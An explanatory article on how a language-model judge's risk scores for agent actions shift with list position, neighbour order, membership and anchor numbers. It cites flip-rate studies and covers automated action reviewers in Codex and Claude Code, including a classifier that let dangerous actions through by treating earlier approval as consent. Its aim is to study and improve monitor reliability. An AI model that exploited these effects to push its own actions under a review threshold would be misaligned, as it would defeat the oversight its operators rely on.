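# Position, order and anchoring effects when language models rate the risk of listed actions

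## What does it mean for an action's risk score to depend on its list?

Position, order and anchoring effects are shifts in a language model's ratings caused by how the prompt presents the items. A model that scores several actions for risk may give the same action a 6 when it is third in the list and a 5 when it is last. It may also score the action lower after a run of very dangerous ones, or give it a score close to an example number in the instructions. These shifts matter when a system acts on the scores. For example, a system that blocks every action scoring 6 or more would block this action in third place but allow it in last place.

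An agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. In many systems, a second model, the judge, rates how much harm each proposed action could do before the system runs it. This rating is the action's risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system blocks it or sends it to a person.

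In March 2026, OpenAI added a "guardian" reviewer to its coding agent, Codex. The code change, *Add guardian approval MVP*, let an action through automatically only if its risk score was below 80 out of 100. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends basing such a score on factors including the kind of operation, the sensitivity of the resource, signs that untrusted text has influenced the agent, and unusual sequences of tool calls. It leaves absolute prohibitions to fixed rules and uses the score to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs approval.

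Automated review of actions is now routine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, in which the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions sent to it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a model that checks actions before they run has become the default in Anthropic's Claude Code. That model returns a yes-or-no verdict instead of a number, but the rest of its prompt matters just as much as it would for a numerical score.

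### Three layouts

**Single-item rating** puts one action in each prompt, so the judge sees no other candidates. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses such a prompt, with the tool's name, a shortened version of its arguments and a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. Scores up to 0.3 mean low risk and scores from 0.85 mean critical risk.

**List rating**, which papers call batching, puts several actions in one prompt and asks for one score each. Some agents already produce suitable lists. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose four or eight candidate actions at every turn and showed them all to a second model. That model picked the most promising candidate and gave no risk scores, but a risk judge could rate the candidates at the same step.

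In a **running conversation**, the judge receives actions one at a time while earlier requests and verdicts stay in the prompt. In mid-March 2026, Codex's developers began to reuse one guardian session across approvals but cleared its history before each review so that earlier decisions would not affect later ones, according to the commit text in Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, a profile of one contributor. By the time of a later change, *Add guardian follow-up reminder*, earlier reviews stayed in the prompt. In one of that change's tests, a previous verdict of low risk, with a score of 5, appears before the next request, with an instruction between them to use prior reviews "as context, not binding precedent".

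Designers choose lists partly to reduce cost, because a list needs the instructions only once, while separate prompts repeat them for every action. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens per action, five separate prompts take 5,500 input tokens and one list takes 1,500, although the difference in cost is smaller when the provider stores and reuses the instructions. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) gives a larger example, in which labelling 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls with one text and one variable per call, but 4,000 calls with 25 texts and all four variables per call.

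Scoring actions in one list also lets the model compare them. Separate scores "must place actions with different purposes on a comparable scale" (*Mid-Harness*, 2026), and an action that looks reasonable in isolation may be worse than another on offer. Comparing candidates in pairs avoids the problem of scale but takes 28 calls for eight candidates, against one call for a list. However, seeing the alternatives does not always improve judgement. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions by scoring them jointly and separately. On one benchmark's selection tasks, the best joint method chose correctly 42% of the time and the best separate method 63%, while joint scoring led by about two points in choosing functions to call.

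### Five actions on a file server

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a company file server. The agent proposes five actions, and a judge scores the risk of each from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 6. The scores are invented.

- A: report how much space each folder uses (score 0)
- B: compress log files older than 90 days (score 3)
- C: delete the folder "old_builds" (score 6)
- D: move the payroll archive to an outside cloud account (score 7)
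- E: delete all nightly snapshots (score 9)

The system allows A and B and blocks the rest. C's score is exactly at the threshold, so any change that lowers it by a point would lead the system to allow C. Four such changes are possible without rewording C.

| What changes | List in the prompt | Score of C | Decision on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C, D, E | 6 | blocked |
| Slot | A, B, D, E, C | 5 | goes ahead |
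| Order of neighbours | E, D, C, B, A | 5 | goes ahead |
| Membership | A, B, C, F, G | 5 | goes ahead |
| Example score | A, B, C, D, E, after a sample answer with the score 2 | 5 | goes ahead |

An action's slot is its place in the list, and its neighbours are the other actions in the prompt. Moving C from third to last changes its slot but keeps its neighbours in the same order. Reversing the list leaves C in third place but reverses the order of its neighbours. Membership means which neighbours C has, and it changes here when F (wipe the server's disks) and G (publish the password file) replace D and E. The sample answer is an anchor, meaning a number in the prompt that shifts the rating towards itself. Designers often include a sample only to show the output format. Others supply numbers on purpose. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using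 an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) gives its judge a fixed risk score for every tool. Any of these changes could also raise a score, and an action just below the threshold would then be blocked.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, report a real case of this pattern from school grading. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to grade a correct science answer. Graded alone, the answer received "correct" with a probability of 0.97. When it was placed in slot 14 among 24 other answers, it received "partial" with a probability of 1.00. A second random list also produced "partial", and a third produced "correct". Rewording the instruction with the first list made no difference. The model's confidence was high in every list, so it could not be used to detect the wrong grades.

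### Why nothing in a standard model prevents this

A language model writes its answer from left to right, and each new piece of text depends on everything before it. In list rating the prompt holds all the actions, and the answer is a series of scores. Let *u* stand for the instructions, *x* for the texts of all *k* actions, and *y*₁ to *y*ₖ for their scores in slot order. The probability of a complete answer is then

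p(y | u, x) = p(y₁ | u, x) × p(y₂ | u, x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | u, x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

This is Xie and Alanwar's factorisation with the instructions written out. The score in slot *t* depends on the instructions, on every action in the prompt (including those further down the list) and on every score already written. When the model scores C in the list A to E, its input includes the texts of D and E and the scores 0 and 3 for A and B. In the reversed list, the earlier scores might be 8 for E and 7 for D.

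Xie and Alanwar call the influence of the other items' texts the text channel and the influence of earlier scores the verdict channel. Only the text channel can affect the first item's score, because no score precedes it. In a running conversation, unlike a list, later actions do not exist yet, so an action's score can depend on earlier actions and scores but not on later ones. When the model rates a single action, the expression reduces to p(y | u, xᵢ), where xᵢ is that action's text.

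Training could teach a model to ignore the other items, but the architecture does not require it to. Earlier labels can affect an item's rating even when they carry no information about that item. For example, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scored several chains of reasoning jointly by where each first goes wrong. The joint score could become spuriously large when every chain had the same label, regardless of where the errors actually were.

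The property that list rating silently assumes is separability. Write *c* for an item's context: its slot, its neighbours and their order. Write Yᵢ(c) for the score of item *i* in that context. A judge is separable if

Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′) for every item *i* and every pair of contexts *c* and *c′*.

Xie and Alanwar also define a weaker version of separability that applies to decisions. If D scores 7 in one list and 8 in another, the judge's scores are not separable, but D is blocked in both cases. Decisions stop being separable only when a change of list moves an action's score across the threshold.

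Separability does not cover anchors in the instructions. A sample answer with the score 2, for example, is part of *u*, which is the same for every context. A judge's scores could be independent of slots and neighbours and still all be too low because of that sample. Moving from a list to one action per prompt removes the influence of the other actions but leaves the sample answer in place.

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, split a list score into parts that make this dependence measurable. For a fixed set of candidates, μ is an item's average score over all the orders in which the prompt could list them. The order residual, δ, is the item's deviation from that average in any one order, so its score in that order is μ + δ. Five actions have 120 possible orders. If C scores 6.0 in the order A to E and averages 5.6 over all 120, its residual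 in that order is +0.4. If C scores 6.2 when rated alone, its list average differs from that score by −0.6, which Frohmann and colleagues call the width effect.

### When another action is evidence about risk

Some dependence on the list is justified, and how much depends on what the list contains.

The five file-server actions are alternatives, so the agent will carry out at most one of them. The agent's sampling or the program that builds the prompt determines their order, which does not affect what deleting "old_builds" would do to the server. Order is therefore never evidence about an alternative's risk, and any change in score caused by reordering alone is an error.

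Neighbouring actions are a harder case because they can clarify the situation. If another candidate is "restore old_builds from last night's tape copy", that shows a copy exists, so deletion is less dangerous and a lower score for C is reasonable. A neighbour that is only more alarming, such as wiping the disks, doesn't change the consequences of C and so should not change its score.

Li and colleagues give the general argument for letting candidates affect each other's scores. Separate scoring uses the state, the question and one candidate, while joint scoring can also use the rest of the set. Some questions can't be answered without the rest of the set. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but replacing the 8 with a 1 makes the median 2. A judge that scores each number separately must rank 2 and 5 the same way both times, so it must get one of the medians wrong. Choosing the best action also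 depends partly on the other candidates, but whether an action is too dangerous to run mostly doesn't, because a fixed threshold applies to the action's own consequences. The need for comparison is therefore a weaker reason to use lists for risk scores than for selection. A designer who knows that a tape copy exists can also put that fact in the description of the situation, where it informs every score.

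The steps of a plan are different, since the agent intends to carry out all of them in sequence. Copying a folder to an archive and then deleting the original is fairly safe, but deleting it first leaves nothing to copy. The order therefore affects the risk, and a judge that scored each step without regard to the others would miss real danger. For example, the risk of "run cleanup.sh" depends on what an earlier step wrote in the script. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes rules for such cases. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of commands joined with "&&" as a single action, and when the agent writes code to a file and later runs that file, the classifier judges the code itself.

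Even in a plan, earlier steps should affect a later step's score only through what they do. Changing the judge's score for step one from 3 to 8 should not change the score for step two, because the judge's number is not a fact about the server. Human approval can properly affect a later score, because it is evidence about whether the user wants the action. Under the Codex reminder, the reviewer should treat a previously rejected action as authorised if the user approves it after learning the concrete risks. But a judge can also read too much into an approval. Among the dangerous actions that Claude Code's classifier let through, Anthropic found cases in which the classifier had accepted approval of a similar earlier action as consent for the new one.

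In a fair test, an experimenter can shuffle a list of alternatives and count every change in score as an error. The steps of a plan have to stay in place, so the experimenter can alter only the earlier scores or the numbers in the instructions.

### Flip rate and AUROC

The flip rate is the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the server's administrator marks C, D and E as harmful and A and B as harmless, and the judge scores the list in two orders.

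| Action | Harmful? | Listed A to E | Listed E to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: report folder sizes | no | 0 | 0 |
| B: compress old logs | no | 3 | 4 |
| C: delete "old_builds" | yes | 6 | 5 |
| D: move payroll archive | yes | 7 | 7 |
| E: delete snapshots | yes | 9 | 8 |

Only C crosses the threshold of 6, so one of the five decisions changes and the flip rate is 20%. In both orders, the harmful action scores higher in all six pairs of one harmful and one harmless action, so AUROC is 1.0. If B had scored 5 in the reversed list, it would have tied with C, and AUROC for that order would have been 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.

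AUROC doesn't detect the flip because it depends only on the ranking of the scores, whereas a threshold decision depends on their values. A third list might produce scores of 0, 1, 4, 5 and 7. The ranking is still perfect, but C and D now both go ahead, and the flip rate against the first list is 40%.

Accuracy at the threshold is not much better as a warning that scores depend on the list. Xie and Alanwar show that the flip rate between two conditions equals e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of wrong decisions in each condition and e₁₂ is the share of items decided wrongly in both. Two layouts with 20% errors each can therefore have a flip rate of zero if the errors fall on the same items, or 40% if they fall on entirely different ones.

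Decisions change most often for borderline items. If the judge blocks an action in a fraction *p* of all random lists, it decides differently on two such lists with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for an action that the judge blocks half the time and 18% for one that it blocks nine times out of ten. Apart from small numerical noise in the computation, the average of this probability over all items is zero only if the decisions are separable. When Xie and Alanwar regrouped 2,000 items at random, 11–22% of decisions changed on their two ambiguous tasks, while AUROC stayed within 0.033 of its single-item value. The items were social-media comments and students' answers. Most experiments on these effects also have models rate texts rather than actions.

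## How many decisions change when the same items are reordered or regrouped?

The flip rates of 11–22% come from an experiment that Xie and Alanwar published in October 2026. They used three tasks that have human labels, with 2,000 items each. In the harm task, a model rates social-media comments from 0 (safe) to 4 (dangerous, such as a credible threat), and a rating of 2 or more counts as harmful. In the grading task, it marks students' answers to science questions as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and the decision is whether the answer is correct. In the third task, it predicts from a customer's review how many stars they gave a local business, and the decision is whether they gave four or more.

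Each model rated all 2,000 items individually and also in 80 lists of 25. It did the list ratings three times, with the items randomly divided into new lists each time. Each new division changed an item's slot, its neighbours and their order. The five main models are open-weight and have 4 to 9 billion parameters. Xie and Alanwar later repeated the harm and grading tasks with four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters.

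Some decisions change whenever anything in a prompt changes, so a flip rate means little without a baseline. For baselines, Xie and Alanwar kept the lists as they were but renamed the item labels (m0 instead of c0), reworded the instruction, or ran the prompts one at a time instead of several at once, which alters only the rounding in the computation. Rounding changed 0.5–2.1% of the smaller models' decisions on harm and grading. The table shows the flip rate between two random divisions and, in brackets, the largest of the three baselines.

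| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8%) | 9.1% (2.8%) | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5%) | 10.3% (4.7%) | – |
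| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (2.6%) | 5.9% (1.8%) | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (3.2%) | 10.6% (4.3%) | – |

On harm and grading, new lists changed 11–22% of the smaller models' decisions and 6–15% of the larger models'. That is 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points above the baseline for the smaller models and 4.2 to 9.1 points above it for the larger ones. The grading prompt included a reminder that each answer counts on its own, but this did not prevent the changes.

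Comparing only two divisions understates how many items have unstable decisions. Across six lists, between a quarter and a half of the harm and grading items received each of the two decisions at least once.

Decisions based on star ratings were much more stable, with only 2.9–3.9% flipping. Putting reviews in a new list changed the number of stars for 16–21% of them, but about four in five of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as from five stars to four. This task was easy for the smaller models, which had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72–0.83 on the other two tasks.

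### Confident ratings and short lists

Looking for the items a model is unsure about will not find all the unstable ones. Xie and Alanwar counted a model as sure of an item if it put at least 90% of the probability on one side of the threshold when rating that item alone. On harm and grading, unsure items flipped 14–38% of the time between two divisions of the items, and sure items flipped 6–21% of the time. The share of unsure items ranged from 2.4% to 47.8%, depending on the model and task. Where only 2.4% of items are unsure, sending those to a person would leave nearly all the flips in place.

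Shortening the list helps only modestly, because most of the changes in decisions appear once an item has four neighbours. With five items per list, 9–16% of decisions on harm and grading differed from the model's decision about the same item alone, compared with 11–20% with 25 items and 12–23% with 50. An agent might produce four or eight candidate actions at each turn, which is about as long as the shortest lists in the experiment.

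These last figures compare list rating with single-item rating, so they include any general change in how strictly a model rates items in a list. On harm, for example, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments when it rated them one at a time and 31% when it rated them in lists.

### Separating order, slot and membership

A new random list changes an item's position, its neighbours and the order of those neighbours all at once. To separate these changes, Xie and Alanwar built further lists that make only some of them. For a comment that first appeared in slot 7 among 24 others, one new list keeps it there and reorders the same neighbours. Another shuffles the whole list, including the comment. A third keeps the comment in slot 7 and replaces all its neighbours. The flip rates below are averages over the five smaller models on harm and grading.

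| New list | Order of neighbours | Slot | Membership | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same slot, neighbours rearranged | new | same | same | 10.8% |
| Whole list shuffled | new | new | same | 13.6% |
| Same slot, different neighbours | new | same | new | 13.1% |
| New random list | new | new | new | 14.8% |

Subtraction then gives each factor's contribution. A new random list differs from a shuffled one only in its membership, so membership on its own adds 14.8 − 13.6 = 1.2 points. The slot on its own adds 14.8 − 13.1 = 1.7 points. Rearranging the neighbours accounts for 10.8 points. The remaining 1.1 points come from slot and membership acting together, for example when certain neighbours affect an item only if it is near the end of the list.

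The subtraction works here because half of a flip rate equals the variance of the yes-or-no decision over the factors that change, and this variance splits into separate parts when the factors are independent. Flip rates do not usually add up this way, because a second change can undo a flip caused by the first.

Xie and Alanwar made the same calculation for the underlying score, the continuous quantity that a threshold turns into a decision. Each cell below gives the average share, with the range over models and tasks in brackets.

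| Factor | Share of flips | Share of the score's variation between lists |
|---|---|---|
| Order of neighbours | 73% (62–80%) | 56% (42–69%) |
| Slot | 12% (5–17%) | 22% (9–32%) |
| Membership | 8% (0–14%) | 15% (1–25%) |
| Slot and membership together | 7% (−2 to 16%) | 7% (−7 to 18%) |

A true share cannot be negative, so the negative values are sampling error. The share for order also includes rounding noise and every joint effect that involves order. For example, if a threatening comment matters only when it comes just before the item, the calculation counts that effect in the share for order, although it also depends on which comments are in the list.

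The estimate for membership is the least certain. Xie and Alanwar's original measure, chosen before the runs, put the share due to membership at a given slot at 22–44%. They then found that it gave the first slot too much weight, and correcting this lowered the range to 10–30%. A later run, in which the models rated every list in nine different orders, gave a firmer figure of 11–22% for membership alone, measured on the underlying score. Shuffling a fixed list does not remove this part, however many times it is repeated.

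The first slot distorted the measure because items there are less sensitive to the rest of the list. When the experiment kept an item in place and reordered its neighbours, 4.0% of decisions changed in the first slot, compared with 10–12% in the other slots tested. The first item has no scores before it, but later items are influenced by both their neighbours' texts and earlier scores, as Xie and Alanwar confirmed by editing answers partway through.

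Most flips, then, need no change of neighbours at all, and in a list of alternative actions such flips are always errors.

### Why small shifts in score flip many decisions

A flip rate of 15% suggests that lists change scores a great deal. In fact, small changes are enough.

Suppose a judge's underlying risk scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is at the median. Suppose also that the list contributes 1% of the variance of these scores and the items contribute the rest. The total variance is 2.5² = 6.25, so the list's share is 0.0625, or a standard deviation of only 0.25 points.

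Suppose each item appears in two independent lists. Each score contains its own random shift, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.25 = 0.35 points. The average size of that difference is about 0.8 times that, or 0.28 points. An item's decision flips when the threshold lies between its two scores. Near the median of this bell curve, a band one point wide holds about 16% of the items, so a band 0.28 points wide holds 0.28 × 16% = 4.5%. A list effect that accounts for 1% of the variance therefore flips 4.5% of the decisions.

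In general, if *D* is the share of variance that comes from the list, then for a threshold at the median

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

The formula gives a flip rate of 4.5% for *D* = 1% and 14.4% for *D* = 10%, so ten times the variance causes only about three times as many flips. The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of *D* because it depends on how far scores move, which is a standard deviation, while *D* is a share of variance. Halving the flips therefore requires cutting the list's variance to about a quarter.

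Xie and Alanwar estimate that a new random list accounts for 6–24% of the variance in the smaller models' underlying scores on harm and grading, but only 0.5–0.8% on star ratings. Even so, 3–4% of star-rating decisions flip.

The bell curve is an assumption, which was tested by predicting results that had not been used to fit the model. Over six lists, the predicted share of items that receive both decisions was off by 0.4 points on average. Over fifteen lists, the prediction was 1.8 points too low, probably because some items are more sensitive to their context than others.

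A system that reviews actions will usually block only a few of them, so its threshold is far above the median. Few scores lie near such a threshold, and the overall flip rate falls. But the blocked actions are also few, and a larger share of them owe their block to the particular list. The same model gives these figures for a threshold two standard deviations above the median, which blocks 2.3% of actions:

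| Share of variance from the list | Flip rate, threshold at the median | Flip rate, 2.3% blocked | Blocked actions that a second list would let through, 2.3% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 1.9% | 41% |

In this case, two in five blocked actions would no longer be blocked if they were rated in another list, even though the flip rate over all actions is only 1.9%. For rare decisions, the overlap between the sets of blocked actions is therefore more informative than the flip rate over all actions.

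### Why accuracy hardly changes

The main evidence in favor of long lists comes from text annotation in the social sciences. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets in lists of one to 1,000, on four variables such as whether a tweet concerned content moderation. With up to 100 tweets per list, six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, while token costs fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any length. Several models named a tweet's topic more accurately in longer lists, possibly because the other tweets clarified the boundaries between categories. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano clearly failed, losing 27–36 points in very long lists and often returning answers that the program could not read. The researchers conclude that lists of 25 to 100 are safe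 for most current models.

Models can also give unusable answers when lists are short. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that with ten items per prompt, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable output for 72% of the items on one political-science task. A designer would notice this failure at once but could miss a flipped decision, which looks like any other.

The accuracy results and the flip rates are compatible, because tweets that a model labels correctly only in the new layout can offset those it labels correctly only in the old one, leaving accuracy unchanged. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and ran each condition once, so their design cannot show how many labels a second shuffle would change.

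They also argue that the error from long lists is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which was 6–21% in their data. But this compares a net change in accuracy with the rate at which coders disagreed on individual items. A model's flip rate would be a better comparison, and Xie and Alanwar found flip rates of 11–22% for small models, which is about as large as the human disagreement.

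AUROC is similarly insensitive. For the five smaller models, moving from single-item rating to lists of 25 changed it by −0.033 to +0.010 on harm and grading. Qwen3-4B's AUROC on grading rose from 0.796 to 0.805 in lists, although moving items to a new list changed 12.9% of the model's decisions. AUROC is even more misleading for the larger models on harm, where it rose by 0.011 to 0.057 in lists, mainly because the models gave many comments the same level when rating them alone, and ties lower AUROC. Someone validating these models on labelled comments would have preferred lists, even though 8–15% of the decisions depended on which list a comment was in.

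Much of the gap arises because AUROC falls roughly in proportion to the random variance that the list adds to scores, while the number of flips grows with the square root of that variance. Under Xie and Alanwar's model, a judge's AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.788 if the list contributes 10% of the variance within the harmful items and within the harmless ones, but only to 0.799 if it contributes 1%. The AUROC loss is ten times smaller in the second case, but the number of flips is only about three times smaller.

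AUROC also stays the same when all scores shift together. GLM-4-32B flagged 66% of comments as harmful when it rated them alone, but 49% when it rated them in lists. A system with a fixed threshold would therefore have let many more comments through with lists, even though AUROC, the usual measure, rose from 0.800 to 0.857.

How much these changes matter depends on the use. A researcher estimating what share of 100,000 tweets concern content moderation can accept many changed labels if the changes cancel out. Cancelling out doesn't help a system that blocks individual actions, because wrongly blocking a harmless action doesn't make up for allowing a dangerous one.

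Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide from titles and abstracts which of 6,642 studies belonged in five software-engineering reviews. The models judged the studies both one at a time and in random lists of 20. Moving from single studies to lists changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review.

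Their quality measure, F2, combines the share of relevant studies that a model finds with the share of its selections that are relevant, and gives more weight to the first. In one review, where only 71 of 2,048 studies were relevant, Llama's F2 rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it used lists, even though 85 decisions got worse and only 29 improved. The model gained 29 relevant studies, lost 13 that it had previously included, and added 72 irrelevant ones. F2 rose because the net gain of 16 relevant studies outweighed the 72 false inclusions. Risk rating has a similar imbalance, with few harmful actions among many harmless ones, so a safety measure that gives more weight to catching harmful actions could also rise when most of the changed decisions are wrong.

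Hida and colleagues also found that the direction of the change differed between reviews. In the four reviews where fewer than 20% of studies were relevant, lists raised the share of studies Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, lists lowered it by 25.3 points. One possible explanation is that a model given 20 studies at once tends to select a moderate share of them. The experiment cannot establish this, because only one review was balanced and only one arrangement of lists was used.

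Llama's answers to lists seem to vary little at random. When Hida and colleagues kept the lists the same but added a sentence stating how common relevant studies were, Llama changed none of its 6,642 decisions. However, the researchers did not repeat identical calls, so random variation could still explain some of the decisions that changed between single studies and lists.

### What a threshold keeps after reshuffling

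Frohmann and colleagues measured the stability of search results. For each query, a model graded 100 passages for relevance from 0 to 3, with 20 passages in each prompt. They averaged the four possible grades for each passage, weighted by the model's probabilities, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. They kept every passage that scored above a threshold they had set on other queries. They then reshuffled the 100 passages ten times, which changed both the order within each prompt and which passages shared a prompt.

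The overlap between two orders is the number of passages that the threshold kept in both, divided by the number it kept in at least one. An overlap of 1 means that the two sets are identical. Averaged over 18 test collections, the overlap was 0.439 for Qwen3-4B without special training and 0.707 for GPT-5.4. If each order kept 50 passages, the two sets would share about 31 passages at an overlap of 0.439 and about 41 at 0.707. GPT-5.4's overlap ranged from 0.58 to 0.85 across collections.

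An overlap is not directly comparable to Xie and Alanwar's flip rates, because it leaves out the items that fall below the threshold in both orders. An overlap of 0.439 corresponds to a flip rate of about 39% if 50 of 100 passages pass the threshold in each order, but about 8% if only 10 pass.

Part of GPT-5.4's instability is run-to-run noise. When Frohmann and colleagues sent it the same passages in the same order a second time, 96.3% of its grades stayed the same. That check covered only three queries, and they did not measure how much the noise alone lowers the overlap. Noise matters much less for the models they ran themselves. A version of Qwen3-4B that they had trained for consistency kept sets of passages that overlapped by 0.985 across runs with the order fixed.

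The Qwen3-4B result also shows that order can matter even when a model does not see its own earlier scores. Frohmann and colleagues appended a finished answer with a placeholder grade of 0 for every passage and read the model's probabilities at each placeholder. The earlier grades in the prompt were always the same, so only the passages and their arrangement could change the result. A passage's slot and which of the five prompts it was in together explained less than a fifth of the variation in its score. Most of the rest probably came from the other passages in the prompt. This fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that an item's own slot is a minor factor compared with how its neighbours are arranged.

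The instability also affects later steps. In one test, one model scored ten passages and a second model answered questions using the top five. Reordering the passages for the scorer changed the answer in 22% of comparisons with Qwen3-4B as the scorer and in 9% with GPT-5.4. In another test, the scorer rated four to eight responses to a request, and the best and worst became a training example for another model. Reordering the responses changed the chosen pair 88% of the time with Qwen3-4B and 49% with GPT-5.4. These lists of responses were about as long as an agent's set of candidate actions, but picking the best and worst is less stable than applying a threshold, because the pair changes whenever either member does.

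### Larger models and clearer cases

Larger models flip fewer decisions in some families. The large version of Gemma 4 had a lower flip rate than the small one on both harm (8.4% vs. 13.0%) and grading (5.9% vs. 10.7%), and the larger GLM-4 also flipped less often than the smaller one. But in the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model flipped 14.6% of harm decisions, more than the 4-billion-parameter model. Xie and Alanwar don't claim a trend because they had only one large model in two of the families and ran the large models on different hardware.

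Increasing model size seems to reduce the effect of trivial prompt changes more than the effect of lists. In an earlier run on 2,000 comments, Xie and Alanwar found that renaming the labels changed 24.2% of single-item decisions for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2% at 4 billion and 1.1% at 8 billion. Moving from single comments to lists changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8% of decisions, respectively. A developer who tests a judge by rewording its prompt could therefore conclude that it is stable when many of its decisions still depend on the list.

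There is less evidence from commercial models. It includes results for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Jev 1.13, a closed moderation model that Xie and Alanwar tested on two sets of Chinese comments. Rating 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% of Jev's decisions on one set and 10.7% on the other, while repeating the same lists changed 1.7% and 1.5%. None of these studies measured flips for a commercial model stronger than GPT-5.4. Nearly all the open-weight models also gave their ratings without first reasoning in writing, so the results are weak evidence about judges that do.

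The kind of item matters at least as much as the model. The same five small models flipped 11–22% of decisions on comments and student answers but under 4% on star ratings. A judge rating actions could flip at close to either rate, depending on the actions. Reporting the size of a folder and wiping a server are as easy to tell apart as a one-star and a five-star review. Deleting a folder called "old_builds" is more like a borderline comment, because the risk depends on facts the action's text does not contain.

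## Which positions do models favour?

In Xie and Alanwar's lists, an item's position on its own caused only about an eighth of the flips. A preference for certain positions still matters because it shifts ratings in the same direction every time, so a system that always lists its actions in the same order would repeat the same error at every step.

Besides the actions, a prompt for rating risk may list the levels of the scale, from "1: harmless" to "5: catastrophic", and the criteria that the model should score, such as how hard an action is to undo and how much data it exposes. Models have position preferences in all of these lists. The favoured position varies, and even the same model can favour the first item in one task and the second in another.

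### Two answers, shown in both orders

Most of the evidence about item position comes from pairwise comparisons. A model picks the better of two answers to a question, then judges them again with their order swapped. Zheng and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2023) were among the first to show that the swap can reverse the verdict, as Brocai and Becker (2026) recount in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. Evaluators have since commonly asked for both orders and combined the results.

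A judge may reverse its verdict when two answers are swapped because of position bias or because it varies at random. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares the two explanations. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p*, independently in each order, the two orders produce different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*, the winners differ whenever it picks the same slot twice, which has probability q² + (1 − q)² and is at least 50%. In that study, 55.4% of swapped pairs had different winners, more than this kind of random variation can produce. A Gemma judge picked the first answer about 88% of the time, which implies different winners for 79% of its pairs. The Llama and Qwen judges stayed below 50%, so their reversals could come from either cause.

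The direction of the changes is more informative. Random changes should split about evenly between the slots, while position bias makes the split lopsided. Several studies from 2026 allow this check:

- Brocai and Becker had six small models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality.
- *BayesJudge* (2026) covers comparisons of news summaries.
- Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding in which one answer is objectively correct.
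- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) averages over several judges and languages.

The table shows how often a judge chose the first slot, counting only the pairs on which it chose the same slot in both orders.

| Judge | Task | Share favouring the first slot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | school texts | 97% | Brocai and Becker |
| GPT-5.4-mini | student essays | 3% | Brocai and Becker |
| Ministral-3-14B | school texts | 89% | Brocai and Becker |
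| Ministral-3-14B | student essays | 2% | Brocai and Becker |
| Gemma-3-4B | both | 100% | Brocai and Becker |
| GPT-4o-mini | summaries | 9% | *BayesJudge* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | summaries | 0.1% | *BayesJudge* |
| GPT-4.1 mini | JudgeBench | 84% | Li, Miao and colleagues |
| Jev 1.13 | JudgeBench | 36% | Li, Miao and colleagues |
| Average of several judges | multilingual answers | 78% | *PRIMEAPE* |

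GPT-5.4-mini almost always favoured the first text in one task and the second in the other, so testing a model on one kind of material does not show which position it will favour on another. The strength of the preference also varies with language. In *PRIMEAPE*, the preference for the first answer was at least twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

### How the quality of the items changes the preference

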